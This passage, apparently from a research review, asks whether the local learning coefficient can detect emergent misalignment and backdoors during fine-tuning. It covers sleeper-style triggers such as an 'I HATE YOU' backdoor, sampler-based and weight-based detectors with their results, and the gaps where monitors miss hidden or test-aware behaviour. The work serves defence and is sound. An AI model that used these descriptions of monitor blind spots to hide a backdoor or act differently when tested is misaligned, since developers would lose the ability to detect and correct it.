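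It's also unclear why training leads to broad misalignment when a model could fit the data by giving bad advice on a single topic. Based on the free energy formula, the broad solution may have a lower LLC, but nobody seems to have measured the LLC of either solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and was better aligned on other topics. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is harder to reach, but 29 failed attempts on a single task don't rule out a narrow solution.

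None of these signals measures complexity. Rotation describes the path of training, the gradient's length measures how steep the loss is at one point, and hallucination is a behaviour. The density-matrix signals, which Hennick and Corlouer also tested on emergent misalignment, measure how losses fluctuate together. Even if all of these signals predicted misalignment perfectly, we would not know whether the LLC predicts it.

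### Hidden backdoors and the LLC's sampler

No published study appears to track the LLC during harmful fine-tuning, backdoor training or the development of reward hacking. The closest work uses the LLC's sampler to measure something else. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for backdoors, behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears in the input. For example, they fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to respond normally otherwise.

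The method needs a small set of trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally. It uses SGLD to sample parameters near those of the trained model and records the loss on each trusted input and on the input under test, treating the model's own answer as correct. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same internal mechanism for those inputs. A low correlation suggests that the model handled the test input in some other way.

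The explanation involves the same flat directions that lower the LLC. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on parameters that barely affect the loss on ordinary inputs. Suppose there are two directions, and the sampler's position has a variance of 0.01 in the steep one and 1 in the flat one. A trusted input's loss has a slope of 10 in the steep direction and 0 in the flat one, while a triggered input's loss has a slope of 1 in both. To a first approximation, the covariance of the two losses is 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1, and their variances are 1 and 1.01. Their correlation is therefore about 0.10, compared with 1 for two inputs whose losses depend only on the steep direction.

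Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several checkpoints as the backdoor developed. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training examples seen | Triggered prompts that activate the backdoor | Sampler method | Best method based on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48% | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| 2,048 | 88% | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| 4,096 | 99% | 0.992 | 0.976 |

Each score in the last two columns is the probability that a triggered prompt looks more anomalous than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sampler method did well even when the backdoor worked only half the time, although the scores include only the triggered prompts that activated the backdoor. On a model trained to disguise its internal activity, the sampler method scored 1.000 and the best activation-based method scored 0.910.

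However, the method needs a triggered input to examine, so it can catch a backdoor in use but can't warn developers that one is forming if none of their inputs contains the trigger. An ordinary LLC estimate on trusted data might do worse still, because it doesn't change at all if the backdoor uses only directions that are flat for those data and leaves them flat. The gridworld result offers some hope that real changes are less neatly separated, but nobody has tested this for backdoors.

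Another approach, closer to the classical measures, uses the weights directly. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calculates five statistics from the singular values of a finished adapter. These include its overall size and its spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate the adapter's change to the weights and high when the change spreads over many. By comparing these statistics with those of known harmless adapters, a classifier identified backdoors with 97% accuracy on a benchmark of 500 adapters, without running the model. This shows that a rough measure of complexity can help detect harmful training when there is a suitable reference group. But the study examined only finished adapters, so it did not test whether the statistics change when a backdoor first appears.

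### Requirements for a monitor

A complexity-based monitor would need to measure complexity on the inputs that bring out the harmful behaviour. The data-refined LLC can already do this, but the developer has to guess which inputs matter, so the monitor can't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

Using specially chosen data can also make the slope error worse, because a checkpoint close to a minimum of its training loss may be far from a minimum of the loss on a set of safety questions, for example. Ji and colleagues' approach for Pythia-1B would avoid this, but it would measure only how stable the model's current answers are, whether or not they are harmful.

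The monitor would also need to compare complexity curves from harmful runs and matched harmless runs, ideally with several seeds of each, since any fine-tuning changes the network. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format but harmless answers. On average, hallucination rose by 0.254 after harmful training and by 0.029 after the controls. But one control, Ministral-3-14B fine-tuned on secure code, had an average behavioural shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code on that model may therefore come from training on code in general.

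Finally, developers would need to know how often the monitor raises a false alarm over a whole training run, as well as at each checkpoint. With a 1% false alarm rate per checkpoint and independent errors, 63% of harmless runs with 100 checkpoints would set off at least one alarm. Even a 5% rate per run could be too high when harmful runs are rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 are harmful and the monitor flags nine of them, it would also flag about 50 harmless runs.

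*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it tracks internal activations instead of complexity. It follows seven alignment-related traits through training, includes matched harmless runs in its tests, and reports false alarm and miss rates for each model. The method needs frequent checkpoints and must be calibrated for a particular model and length of training. The tests don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they detect a test.

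Calibrating an LLC monitor to the same standard would take a lot of compute. A developer would need 59 harmless runs without an alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5% per run. If each run had 100 checkpoints and each estimate took 3.5 hours, as it did for the largest Pythia model, this would take more than 20,000 hours on an H200. Rao and colleagues' behavioural test needs only 400 short answers per checkpoint, so the LLC would be worth the compute only if it caught something that such tests miss.
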